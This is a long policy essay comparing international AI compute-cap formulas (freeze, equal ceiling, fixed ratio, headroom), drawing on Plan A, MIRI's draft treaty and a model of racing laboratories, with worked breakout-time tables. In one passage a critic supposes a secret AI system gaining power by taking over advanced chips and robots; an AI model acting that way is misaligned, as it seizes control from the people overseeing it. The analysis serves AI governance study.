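Equal capability wouldn't require equal compute, because the ceiling limits how capable a system is, not how many chips a country owns. In the made-up case, Country A could keep its ten million chips and Country B its two million. Their best systems would be equally capable, but A could run five times as many copies.

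That difference could still upset the balance. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, AI makes the American economy grow by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. After ten years, the American economy has grown about nine times as much as China's, and the United States could easily defeat China. Plan A deals with this by confining AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all the parties monitor. It evidently doesn't treat equal AI systems as enough to keep two countries equally powerful.

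### Why the plan lets others catch up

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wants several companies in several countries to reach comparable capability, partly to prevent a concentration of power, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists spreading power across more companies and countries among the plan's main measures. According to Astral Codex Ten, an uncontrolled race would lead either to disaster or to permanent rule by whoever owned the technology. Preserving the leader's advantage would do nothing to prevent such rule.

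Companies would also have to publish the research they do at frontier training data centres, including model designs, training methods and safety techniques. Trained models and the data centres that serve customers would stay private. 80,000 Hours says that publication would speed up safety research, expose dangerous practices and make the agreement easier to enforce. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* expresses the hope that researchers would learn which methods are frightening and stop using them.

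Publishing better methods would make them less profitable, since every competitor could use them immediately. The plan presents this as an advantage. It aims for progress to come mainly from adding chips, because inspectors can count chips and a rival can destroy them if the deal fails, whereas a country can't take back an idea its rival has learned.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the features that would attract China, such as access to American research and time for Chinese companies to catch up, are the ones most likely to make Washington refuse. He also argues that Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. Bessent's and Trump's objections to slowing down support his argument, as do Chinese officials' demands for an equal right to develop. In the scenario, Washington changes its mind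 because it comes to believe it is losing control of its own AI companies. The plan therefore depends on American leaders fearing the race more than parity with China.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for detailing how to make compute visible but including no procedures for making decisions. This matters for the gap because the two countries may want to raise the ceiling at different times. With five times as many chips, A would gain more from each increase than B, so B might call for a delay even if both thought the next step was safe.

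### How open research changes the incentive to race

A second paper from November 2026, Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives some support to the idea that open research would slow a race. It models three laboratories in one country instead of two countries. Each laboratory decides how much of its compute to use for capability research, with 5% always going to safety. The laboratories compete for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's value, and finishing earlier improves the chance of winning it. A one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three.

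Gan calculates how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger before a laboratory would accept it. In a race, the required reduction in cumulative hazard is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of laboratories, r is their monthly discount rate of 0.25%, κ measures how much the prize depends on speed, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3%. A rule that set the same research share for all three laboratories would require only 0.25%.

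The difference has two causes. A laboratory that speeds up gets the whole benefit of finishing earlier but counts only its share of the danger to the industry. It also takes some of its rivals' chance at the prize, which helps that laboratory but adds nothing to the industry's total. The table shows the outcomes.

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
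|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three laboratories, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| A common rule, or all findings shared at once | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Two laboratories race | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Four or five laboratories race | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

Sharing all findings at once has the same effect as a common rule. No laboratory can get ahead, so there is no prize for going faster. Each laboratory's research also moves all three forward together. Each therefore has a third of the control over when they finish and adds a third of the danger, so its control is again in proportion to the danger. Requiring every laboratory to spend 25% of its compute on safety would instead leave the prize for speed in place. The laboratories would respond by raising capability research to 75% of their compute, and the chance of catastrophe would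 fall only to 53.6%.

The 69-month figure is probably too high. Laboratories in the model earn nothing from customers before the takeoff ends, so the only drawback of slowing down is a longer wait for the final payoff. A laboratory that spent 0.06% of its compute on capability research would have practically stopped that research, which would be expensive for a real company. The 18 months and the 75% risk again come from the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would match that speed. The paper shows why publication could weaken the incentive to race, but it doesn't independently confirm how much time Plan A would gain.

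Gan points out that real publication would fall short of the ideal in three ways. A laboratory that published late would have a head start, and by his formula, a three-month delay could raise its odds against a rival by about a quarter. Laboratories could also keep some research private, which would give them a reason to speed up again. Finally, foreign rivals could read what they published, a possibility the model leaves out.

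If only American companies had to publish, their findings would reach China and shrink the lead without slowing Chinese companies. Under Plan A, China would publish too, and its companies are supposed to catch up. But each government would have a strong reason to publish late or keep its best work secret if it thought a small advantage could decide a war. One of the plan's authors has accepted that most of the slowdown in new methods would have to come from regulation, because publication alone wouldn't be enough.

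Gan's laboratories differ from the two countries in that they all have the same compute, so they are level once they share their findings. If A and B shared every finding, A could still use its extra chips to train a better system. Plan A would therefore need its common ceiling to equalise capability, because open research equalises only knowledge.

### What would be left if Plan A collapsed

Friedman reports that the plan's authors estimate a 48% chance that the deal will collapse or be impaired within ten years. A reader of the scenario objected that a collapse at that point would be more dangerous than today's race. Perhaps one or two American companies could build superintelligence first at present, but after years of shared research, dozens of laboratories around the world might be able to build it.

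Gan's results partly support this objection. The chance of catastrophe is 53% when two laboratories race and 81% when four or five do. With more rivals, each laboratory has more to gain by going faster and bears a smaller part of the danger it creates. If each additional laboratory instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the laboratories may race less hard, but the total risk still rises in every case he calculated, from one laboratory to five.

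Plan A's main protection is that each country would build its new data centres where the other could disable them. Friedman mentions sites in Canada, which borders the United States, and Mongolia, which borders China. If either side left the deal to race, it would risk losing the computers it needed. This is close to MAIM, except that the parties would arrange their vulnerability in advance.

Losing the newest chips could set both countries back a long way. If compute doubled every six months, chips more than two years old would make up a sixteenth of the total. With only those left, research would run at a quarter of its previous speed, assuming, as Gan does, that speed rises with the square root of compute. That would give the governments time to negotiate again. But the companies would keep what they had learned, so the number of potential competitors would stay the same.

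The authors answer the complaint about the lost lead by addressing a different danger, a secret Chinese project. They say the United States wouldn't have used up its lead, because by 2040 it would be very confident that China had no such project. In their worst case, China hides chips equivalent to about 500,000 Nvidia H100s, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses half of them for AI research. The hidden project would have 0.5% as much compute as the open research. By Gan's square-root rule, it would advance at about one-fourteenth of the speed and take about 14 years to do what the open projects could do in one. The group's own model also gives more than a decade.

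This is a good reply to the fear that China would secretly pull ahead, though a hidden project might use published methods to go faster. It doesn't answer the fear that many open competitors would be level when the deal ended. The United States could then no longer pause alone and rely on a lead for safety.

A late collapse might still be less dangerous than a race now, because everyone would know more about safety. In Gan's formula, five years of safety research at the ordinary rate would reduce the danger at every later level by more than 99%. That is surely too optimistic, since it assumes that researchers never run out of useful things to learn from systems that have stopped improving. But the number of competitors matters less if each of them knows how to avoid a disaster, and Plan A would spread safety research as widely as capability research.

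### One training limit with unequal chip stocks

MIRI's draft of November 2025, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would set the same limits on training for every country that joined:

- No training run could use more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- No one could use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Developers would have to report runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before starting them.

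Both countries passed the first limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, long ago. It is about a twentieth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4, and a tenth of its estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The draft would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the limits harder to verify. Without that ban, better methods would eventually allow a dangerous system to be trained below the limit.

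To enforce the limits, governments would move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor their use. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover clusters much smaller than the giant data centres. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factories. The rule wouldn't transfer chips between countries, so A could keep its ten million in declared facilities on its own territory, and B could do the same with its two million.

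The same training limit can apply to both countries despite their unequal stocks, because each has far more chips than it needs to reach that limit. If a chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29,000 chips one day. That is 0.3% of A's chips and 1.4% of B's. The rest could run existing models for customers or do work unrelated to AI. A's larger stock would let it serve more people, but wouldn't entitle it to train a more capable model.

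The treaty would have held both countries to the same limit, but A's larger stock of chips would have left it much better placed to break that limit. This difference would become important if the agreement ended. If each country could put a tenth of its chips into one training run, A would need about two weeks to match Grok 4's training compute of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and B would need about ten weeks.

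Inspectors could reduce that advantage by altering data centres so that they can serve customers but can't train models. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* lists such conversions among the verification measures that still need development. Conversions that A could reverse in a week would make little difference, but if they were hard to undo, A could keep more chips for its customers without being able to break out much faster than B.

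The two groups disagree about which kind of agreement would make secret projects more dangerous. The AI Futures Project's team argued that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would give a country little strategic advantage under Plan A, where everyone has powerful AI, but might put it far ahead under a general shutdown, which MIRI's draft resembles. A critic of Plan A replied that a secret system could gain power more easily in a world already full of advanced chips and robots, because it could take them over. Without them, it would have to build an industry that satellites and spies would probably notice. The critic's argument is convincing for a system that needs large factories to become dangerous, but less so for one that could do serious harm through cyberattacks alone.

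Hidden research is a particular problem for MIRI's draft. Under Plan A, new methods would be published, so a rival would at least know about most of them. MIRI's draft would ban the research instead, but researchers can test many new methods on a few chips, as Scher has noted. If China broke the ban and the United States obeyed it, China could move ahead in methods while still appearing to be behind in both chips and models.

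### The lead after one year and after five

Under Plan A, the American capability lead could disappear within about a year of companies being allowed to train again. If the ceiling started at the level of the best American system, American companies would have to wait while Chinese companies caught up. Catching up took 12 months in the earlier example of a six-month lag, but would take about eight if publication doubled the rate at which American advances reached China. An initial shutdown that also stopped Chinese training would delay parity, although Chinese researchers could study the published methods in the meantime.

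After five years, both countries' AI capabilities would have risen together, and several companies in each might be at the ceiling. The United States could still have more chips and therefore run more AI systems. But it could turn those chips into a new capability lead only by leaving the deal, and China could then disable many of the newest chips. China's chips would be vulnerable too, so neither country could count on winning a race it started.

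The capability gap would last longer under MIRI's draft. If companies could keep using models trained before the agreement, the best American models would probably still be ahead a year later, because Chinese companies couldn't legally train equivalents from scratch. They might close part of the gap by distillation, since the draft allows small amounts of further training.

The lead would be much less secure after five years. In a race, a stolen model soon goes out of date, but under a halt it would remain among the best in the world. American companies would have to protect the same files for the whole period, and a single theft could let China catch up. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspections could leak sensitive information and that their agreement would cede the American lead, but they accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence would be more dangerous.

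Continued chip growth would also shorten the American warning time. If both countries kept doubling their compute every six months for five years, the follower in the earlier example could catch up less than a month after breaking out, instead of 12 months after. Growth that fast seems unlikely under an agreement that prevents companies from using the chips to train better models, but the training limit alone wouldn't rule it out.

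## Which cap formula each argument supports

Plan A and MIRI's draft limit AI systems and leave countries with unequal stocks of chips. To turn the arguments about leads and parity into a treaty, negotiators would have to choose a formula and decide what it limits.

### Matching the arguments to the formulas

Some people who want to preserve the American lead have proposed a fixed ratio of compute, but as an export rule rather than a treaty. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) estimate that the United States has 9 to 12 times as much AI compute as China. They would let American companies sell China enough chips to bring the ratio to about 8 or 9 to 1. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wrote a letter asking the Commerce Department to hold China's total to 10% of the American total (House Select Committee on the CCP,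 2025). Both rules would restrict only China, since American companies could still buy as many chips as they liked.

Capping the ratio of sales has a different effect from capping the ratio of stocks. In January 2026 the Trump administration allowed Chinese customers to buy up to half as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as American customers buy. Suppose the same rule covered every chip, and the United States bought 10 units, doubling its stock to 20. China could then buy 5 units, raising its stock from 1 to 6, and the American lead would shrink from tenfold to about threefold.

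A freeze on chips also fits the case for a lead, though this is an inference from how a lead is supposed to work. The leader needs time for safety research before its rival catches up. In Gan's simulations, this catch-up time shrinks during a pause because both countries keep adding chips, even though the ratio between their stocks stays fixed. It would stop shrinking if neither country added chips, so a leader that wants time for safety research should prefer a freeze to a fixed ratio that lets both stocks grow. Anthropic's aim of a lead that keeps growing fits neither formula, since both would stop the leader from pulling further ahead.

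The case for capability parity supports an equal ceiling. Astral Codex Ten explicitly links the two for Plan A, which limits how capable a system may be. Other proposals limit the compute a developer may use to train one system. *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap*, a draft posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, would ban systems above a single worldwide threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for limiting AI or verifying limits. Four of them set numerical limits, with training maximums ranging from 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft to 10²⁷ FLOP in two others. The comparison gives one figure for each proposal, with no separate allowance for each country.

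An equal ceiling on each country's chips is a further step, and matching it to the case for parity is again an inference. Parity concerns how good each country's best systems are. Two countries with the same number of chips could still have unequal systems if one had better methods, and a limit on training could keep their systems roughly equal even if one had far more chips.

The case for mutual vulnerability is compatible with unequal compute, as Hendrycks and colleagues implied by asking for exposed data centres but not equal compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical deal that is very uneven. The United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips, and one of its companies builds a system that can automate almost all remote work. China threatens war if development continues. The two governments then agree that China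 may check that American progress is slow, while the United States carries out few inspections in China because China has so little compute. China might also receive older American models or a share of the economic gains. China's bargaining power comes from its ability to start a war, and it signs without any promise of equal chips.

Headroom is a compromise that none of the three arguments supports by itself. It would leave the leader ahead while giving the follower a reason to sign. The early part of Plan A resembles headroom for capability, because Chinese companies catch up while American ones wait. Applying the idea to chips is an inference.

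| Argument | Formula that fits | What authors state | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lead gives time for safety work | Freeze or fixed ratio | Phillips-Robins and Tan and Moolenaar want a fixed ratio, enforced through export controls | That a treaty should use a ratio or a freeze |
| Capability parity removes the reason to race | Equal ceiling | Astral Codex Ten supports an equal ceiling on capability | That the ceiling should also apply to national chip stocks |
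| Mutual vulnerability deters a bid for dominance | Unequal amounts, with exposed data centres | Hendrycks and colleagues want exposed data centres and don't ask for equal compute | That any of the four formulas could work |
| Both governments have to accept the deal | Headroom | Plan A's authors would let Chinese companies catch up in capability | That the follower should get room to add chips |

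### A worked example of breakout times

Suppose A has 10 units of compute and B has 1. This is close to Phillips-Robins and Tan's estimate of the current ratio, and more lopsided than the opening case's ten million and two million chips. Suppose also that a secret project would give either country a decisive advantage once it had used 30 unit-months of compute. The project would take 30 months with one unit and three months with 10.

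A country's breakout time is then 30 divided by its compute. The other country would get that much warning only if inspectors noticed the project on its first day.

| Cap | A's compute | B's compute | A's breakout time (months) | B's breakout time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 10 | 1 | 3 | 30 |
| Equal ceiling of 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Equal ceiling of 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Fixed ratio of 2 to 1 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
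| Headroom up to 4 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 7.5 |

The two equal ceilings have the same ratio, but one ceiling gives both sides twice as much warning as the other ceiling does. An agreement that specified "equality" and left the number for later would leave the amount of warning undecided.

The shortest breakout time depends only on the larger stock. Letting B rise from 1 unit to 10 leaves A's breakout time at three months and cuts B's from 30 months to three. Reducing A from 10 units to 5 doubles the shortest time to six months. Levelling down therefore slows a sudden breakout, while levelling up only lets a second country break out quickly.

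A fixed ratio does not stop breakout times from falling if both stocks can grow without limit. If A went from 6 units to 12 and B from 3 to 6, the ratio would still be 2 to 1, but A's breakout time would fall from 5 months to 2.5 and B's from 10 months to 5. Moolenaar's letter combines a 10% limit with a wish for an "ever-widening gap" in compute. If both stocks doubled at a constant ratio of 10 to 1, the gap would widen from 9 units to 18, but each side would have half as much warning.

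By this measure alone, the safest cap in the example would be unequal. If A kept 5 units and B kept 0.5, their breakout times would be 6 and 60 months. The shorter time would be the same as under an equal ceiling of 5, and the longer one would be far longer. B might still refuse, because warning helps only a country that can act on it.

Suppose A breaks out, and B finds out a month later and starts its own project in response. Under the freeze, A would finish at month 3 and B at month 31. B would finish six months after A under the 2 to 1 ratio, 5.5 months after A with headroom, and one month after A under either equal ceiling. If B broke out instead, A could discover it as late as 27 months into B's project under a freeze and still finish at the same time as B. A would have to discover it within 5 months under the 2 to 1 ratio and within 4.5 months with headroom.

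An equal cap helps a follower that would respond to a breakout by racing. A follower that would respond with sabotage can manage with fewer chips than the leader, but it needs the leader's data centres to stay exposed and enough warning to act before the leader finishes. The amount of warning depends on how many chips the leader has. Supporters of mutual vulnerability can therefore accept an unequal cap, but they should still favour a low limit for the leader.

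None of the five caps would leave both countries with the 6.89 months of warning that an agreement needs in Gan's illustrative baseline. An equal ceiling would have to be about 4.4 units to do that. One reader of the AI Futures Project's scenario suggested levelling down much further, by destroying many of the existing chips along with the factories and machines that make new ones. The reader guessed that rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years, and that governments could use this time to repair a failed agreement.

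A limit on processing speed would work in a similar way without removing chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, proposals by Miotti and Aguirre both set the training limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, but Miotti's would cap speed at 10¹⁹ FLOP a second and Aguirre's at 10²⁰. A computer running constantly at the maximum speed would take more than three years to reach the training limit under Miotti's proposal and less than four months under Aguirre's.

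### What could change the ranking

The example assumes that A and B start with equally good systems, learn nothing from each other and never find better methods. It also assumes that they could use every chip for the secret project and that doubling the chips would always halve the time. The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows the shortest breakout time for either country.

| Cap | Original example | A already has half of a decisive lead | B alone finds a method three times as efficient | A can divert a tenth of its chips, B half | Diminishing returns |
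|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| Equal ceiling of 10 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Equal ceiling of 5 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Fixed ratio of 2 to 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 20 | 3.9 |
| Headroom up to 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 15 | 3 |

**The existing capability gap.** Suppose a country needs a lead worth 30 unit-months to dominate the other, and A's better systems already give it a lead worth 15. A would then need only 15 more, while B would need 45 because it would first have to make up the 15. Under an equal ceiling of 5 units, A could break out in three months and B in nine, so B would be in more danger than A even though both had the same number of chips.

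This also reverses one of the lessons of the original example, because levelling up in capability can give B more warning even though levelling up in chips doesn't. If the agreement let B use its headroom to draw level while A stood still, B's 4 units would close the gap in just under four months. A would then have to build the whole lead of 30 unit-months again, so its breakout time would rise from 1.5 months back to three. But A would get less warning, since B's breakout time with 4 units would fall from just over 11 months to 7.5.

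If a breakout by B became decisive as soon as B caught up with A, A's capability lead would instead be the part of A's warning worth protecting. Gan makes this assumption in the main example, and it favours a freeze.

**Diffusion.** The more B copies, the less its progress depends on its own chips. In the earlier example of a follower six months behind, diffusion provided 13.3 points of progress a month and the follower's own research only 3.4. Giving that follower four times as many chips would double its own research to 6.8, if research speed rises with the square root of compute. By Gan's formula, its catch-up time would fall from 12 months to about eight. Without diffusion, four times as many chips would halve the catch-up time.

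The leader would therefore give up less by allowing headroom than the chip numbers suggest, at least while the follower had a lot to copy. A freeze would also protect the leader less than it might expect, because B could stay at the agreed chip level and still catch up by stealing a trained model. If B is far behind and copies well, good security may do more to preserve A's lead than a favourable chip ratio.

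Better algorithms reduce the compute that a decisive project needs. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute required for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, the project in the example would need 10 unit-months after one year instead of 30, so the equal ceiling of 5 units would give each side two months of warning instead of six. To preserve six months, the ceiling would have to fall to about 1.7 units at the slowest rate and below 0.1 at the fastest.

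If both countries had the new methods, all the breakout times would shrink by the same factor and the ranking wouldn't change. But one country might discover a method and keep it secret. If B alone found one that was three times as efficient, its breakout time under the equal ceiling of 5 would be two months. Under the freeze, B's breakout time would be ten months, and the shortest would be A's, at three. The 2 to 1 ratio would do best, with a shortest breakout time of 3.3 months, because it would limit A somewhat without giving B many chips to use with its discovery. If A alone found the method, the equal ceiling of 5 would remain the best of the five formulas.

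A cap on compute would do little to prevent such discoveries. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimated that even limiting researchers to the total compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) would have ruled out only about half of the innovations it catalogued. For the same reason, according to the paper, American export controls will probably have little effect on how quickly rival countries find better methods. Scher and colleagues would restrict the research itself and let governments revise the training limits after signing. If a treaty set any of the four formulas as permanent numbers, its limits would become looser each year as methods improved.

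A country running a secret project probably couldn't use all of its declared chips. If each side could divert a tenth of its chips, every breakout time in the original table would be ten times as long and the ranking would stay the same. But one country might be better at hiding chips, perhaps because its government controls more of the data centres. If A could divert a tenth of its chips and B half, the freeze would go from joint worst to best, with a shortest breakout time of 30 months. The shortest time under the equal ceiling of 5 would be only 12 months, because B would have more chips to hide.

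If inspectors could account for 98.5% of each country's chips, as Plan A intends, the missing 1.5% would be 0.15 units under the equal ceiling of 10 units. A project using only those chips would take 200 months. With inspections that good, the choice of formula would have little effect on secret projects. The formula would still matter if a country threw out the inspectors and used its declared chips openly.

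Some chips might never be counted. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban could stockpile chips beforehand and might refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. A hidden stock of half a unit would complete the project in 60 months, whatever the treaty allowed. Changing the formula couldn't prevent that, so inspectors would have to find the chips.

Inspectors would also have to watch how each country divided its chips among projects. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that progress depends on how much compute a single project has. It put Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%. In its scenario, China puts two-thirds of its national compute into one project while American chips remain scattered. If B did this under the 2 to 1 ratio, its main project would have 2 units, while A's largest would have only 1.2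 if A's biggest company held a fifth of the country's chips. B could then have the bigger project with half as many chips as A, unless A's government took over its companies' data centres.

If compute has diminishing returns, with research speed rising as its square root, as Gan assumes, cutting A's chips lengthens its breakout time less than if speed rose in proportion to compute. If A's breakout time with 10 units is still three months, an equal ceiling of 5 would lengthen it to 4.2 months instead of six, and reaching six months would take a ceiling of 2.5. The shorter of the two sides' breakout times would still be longest under the equal ceiling of 5, but its advantage over the 2 to 1 ratio would fall from one month to about a third of a month. A freeze would protect the leader much less, because B's breakout time with 1 unit would be 9.5 months instead of 30. However, letting both stocks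 double would reduce all the breakout times by 29% instead of halving them.

No formula is best under all of these changes. The equal ceiling of 5 and the 2 to 1 ratio do well in most columns because both cut the leader's stock. The freeze does best when the follower is better at hiding chips, and fairly well when the follower might have a secret method.

### Changing the formula over time

The parties wouldn't have to keep one formula for the whole agreement. They could start with a freeze, which wouldn't require anyone to give up chips, then allow B some headroom, and finally move to an equal ceiling. This order is an inference from the arguments, but some authors recommend working in stages. Scher and colleagues describe a staged path towards their full agreement. Friedman would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse.

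In the example, A could start with 10 units and B with 1, with B growing to 4 before both end at 5. If B rose to 5 before A cut anything, the breakout times would be 3 months for A and 6 for B. If A cut to 5 while B was still at 4, they would be 6 months for A and 7.5 for B. Cutting A first is safer by this measure, but A would give up half its chips before knowing whether B would stop at 5.

Small matching steps would reduce that problem. A could retire 1.25 units for every unit B added, starting from the freeze. Halfway through, A would have 7.5 units and a breakout time of 4 months, while B would have 3 units and a breakout time of 10 months. The shorter breakout time would rise at every step, and either side could stop if the other failed to do its part. A might not have to destroy working chips. A reader of the AI Futures Project's scenario thought that most AI chips break after about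 five years of use. If a fifth of A's original stock wore out each year and A didn't replace it, A would reach 5 units in two and a half years.

#### Entering the freeze

An expected freeze gives both countries a reason to buy chips before it begins, because each will keep the chips it already has. A could use an earlier date as the baseline, but the parties would still have to agree on how many chips each country had on that date. Phillips-Robins and Tan report that the Trump administration expected Huawei to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. If B's real stock were 2 units instead of 1, its breakout time would be 15 months, half of what A believed.

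Phillips-Robins and Tan also warn against relying on a single estimate each year. A mistaken estimate could let through a year's worth of chip orders, and the chips would remain in use long after analysts corrected it. During a short freeze, inspectors could check data centres and settle the chip count before anyone added more.

#### From the freeze to headroom

B would mainly fear that A would never let the next stage begin. A could keep finding fault with the inspections while it held ten times as many chips as B. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* complained that Plan A has no procedure for this kind of decision. The parties could fix the date in advance, but then B would receive its headroom even if the inspections weren't working. They could instead make the next stage depend on a test, such as whether inspectors can account for a set share of both countries' chips. That would give B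 a reason to cooperate with inspectors, though A could still dispute the result.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that Huawei produces far less computing power than Nvidia, so B would probably need imported chips to use its headroom. A could therefore control B's growth by deciding how many chips to sell. A could stop this concession more easily, but it couldn't recover chips it had already delivered, and B would have good reason to build its own industry in case the sales ended.

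Permission to train better systems would be harder still to reverse. Barnett argues that governments may be unable to prove they have deleted every copy of a trained model. A model that needs 10,000 or more chips to train may run on only a few. If B used its headroom to train a system that matched A's best and the agreement then failed, returning B to 1 unit of compute wouldn't remove B's new system. The parties could first allow B more chips to serve its customers and later let it train more capable models.

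#### From headroom to an equal ceiling

A has the strongest reason to leave at the final transition, just before it begins to cut its stock. It still has all 10 units then, but B is about to become much harder to outrun. A government that regretted the agreement would do better to break out at that point than after losing half its chips. B has a similar reason to leave once it reaches the ceiling, because it could keep growing just after A has become weaker. Powell's commitment problem would apply to both, and matching steps would help by making each loss of power smaller.

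Gan's results give one reason to expect the agreement to become easier to maintain as the countries become more equal. If two countries differ only in how much control each expects to win in a race, an agreement needs the least warning when they expect equal shares. But more chips for B would also shorten A's warning, so moving towards equality helps overall only if the warning an agreement needs falls faster than the warning A has. Cutting A's stock doesn't lengthen A's own warning. A would need better inspections for that.

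The parties would also need to revise the numbers along the way. If they took three years to reach the equal ceiling and methods became three times as efficient each year, a ceiling of 5 units would allow as much progress at the end as 135 units would have at the start. Gan suggests that a long agreement could require faster detection as time passes or schedule an earlier end to the pause. The parties could also lower the ceiling each year, but A would then have to give up still more chips, and B might never receive the growth that persuaded it to sign.
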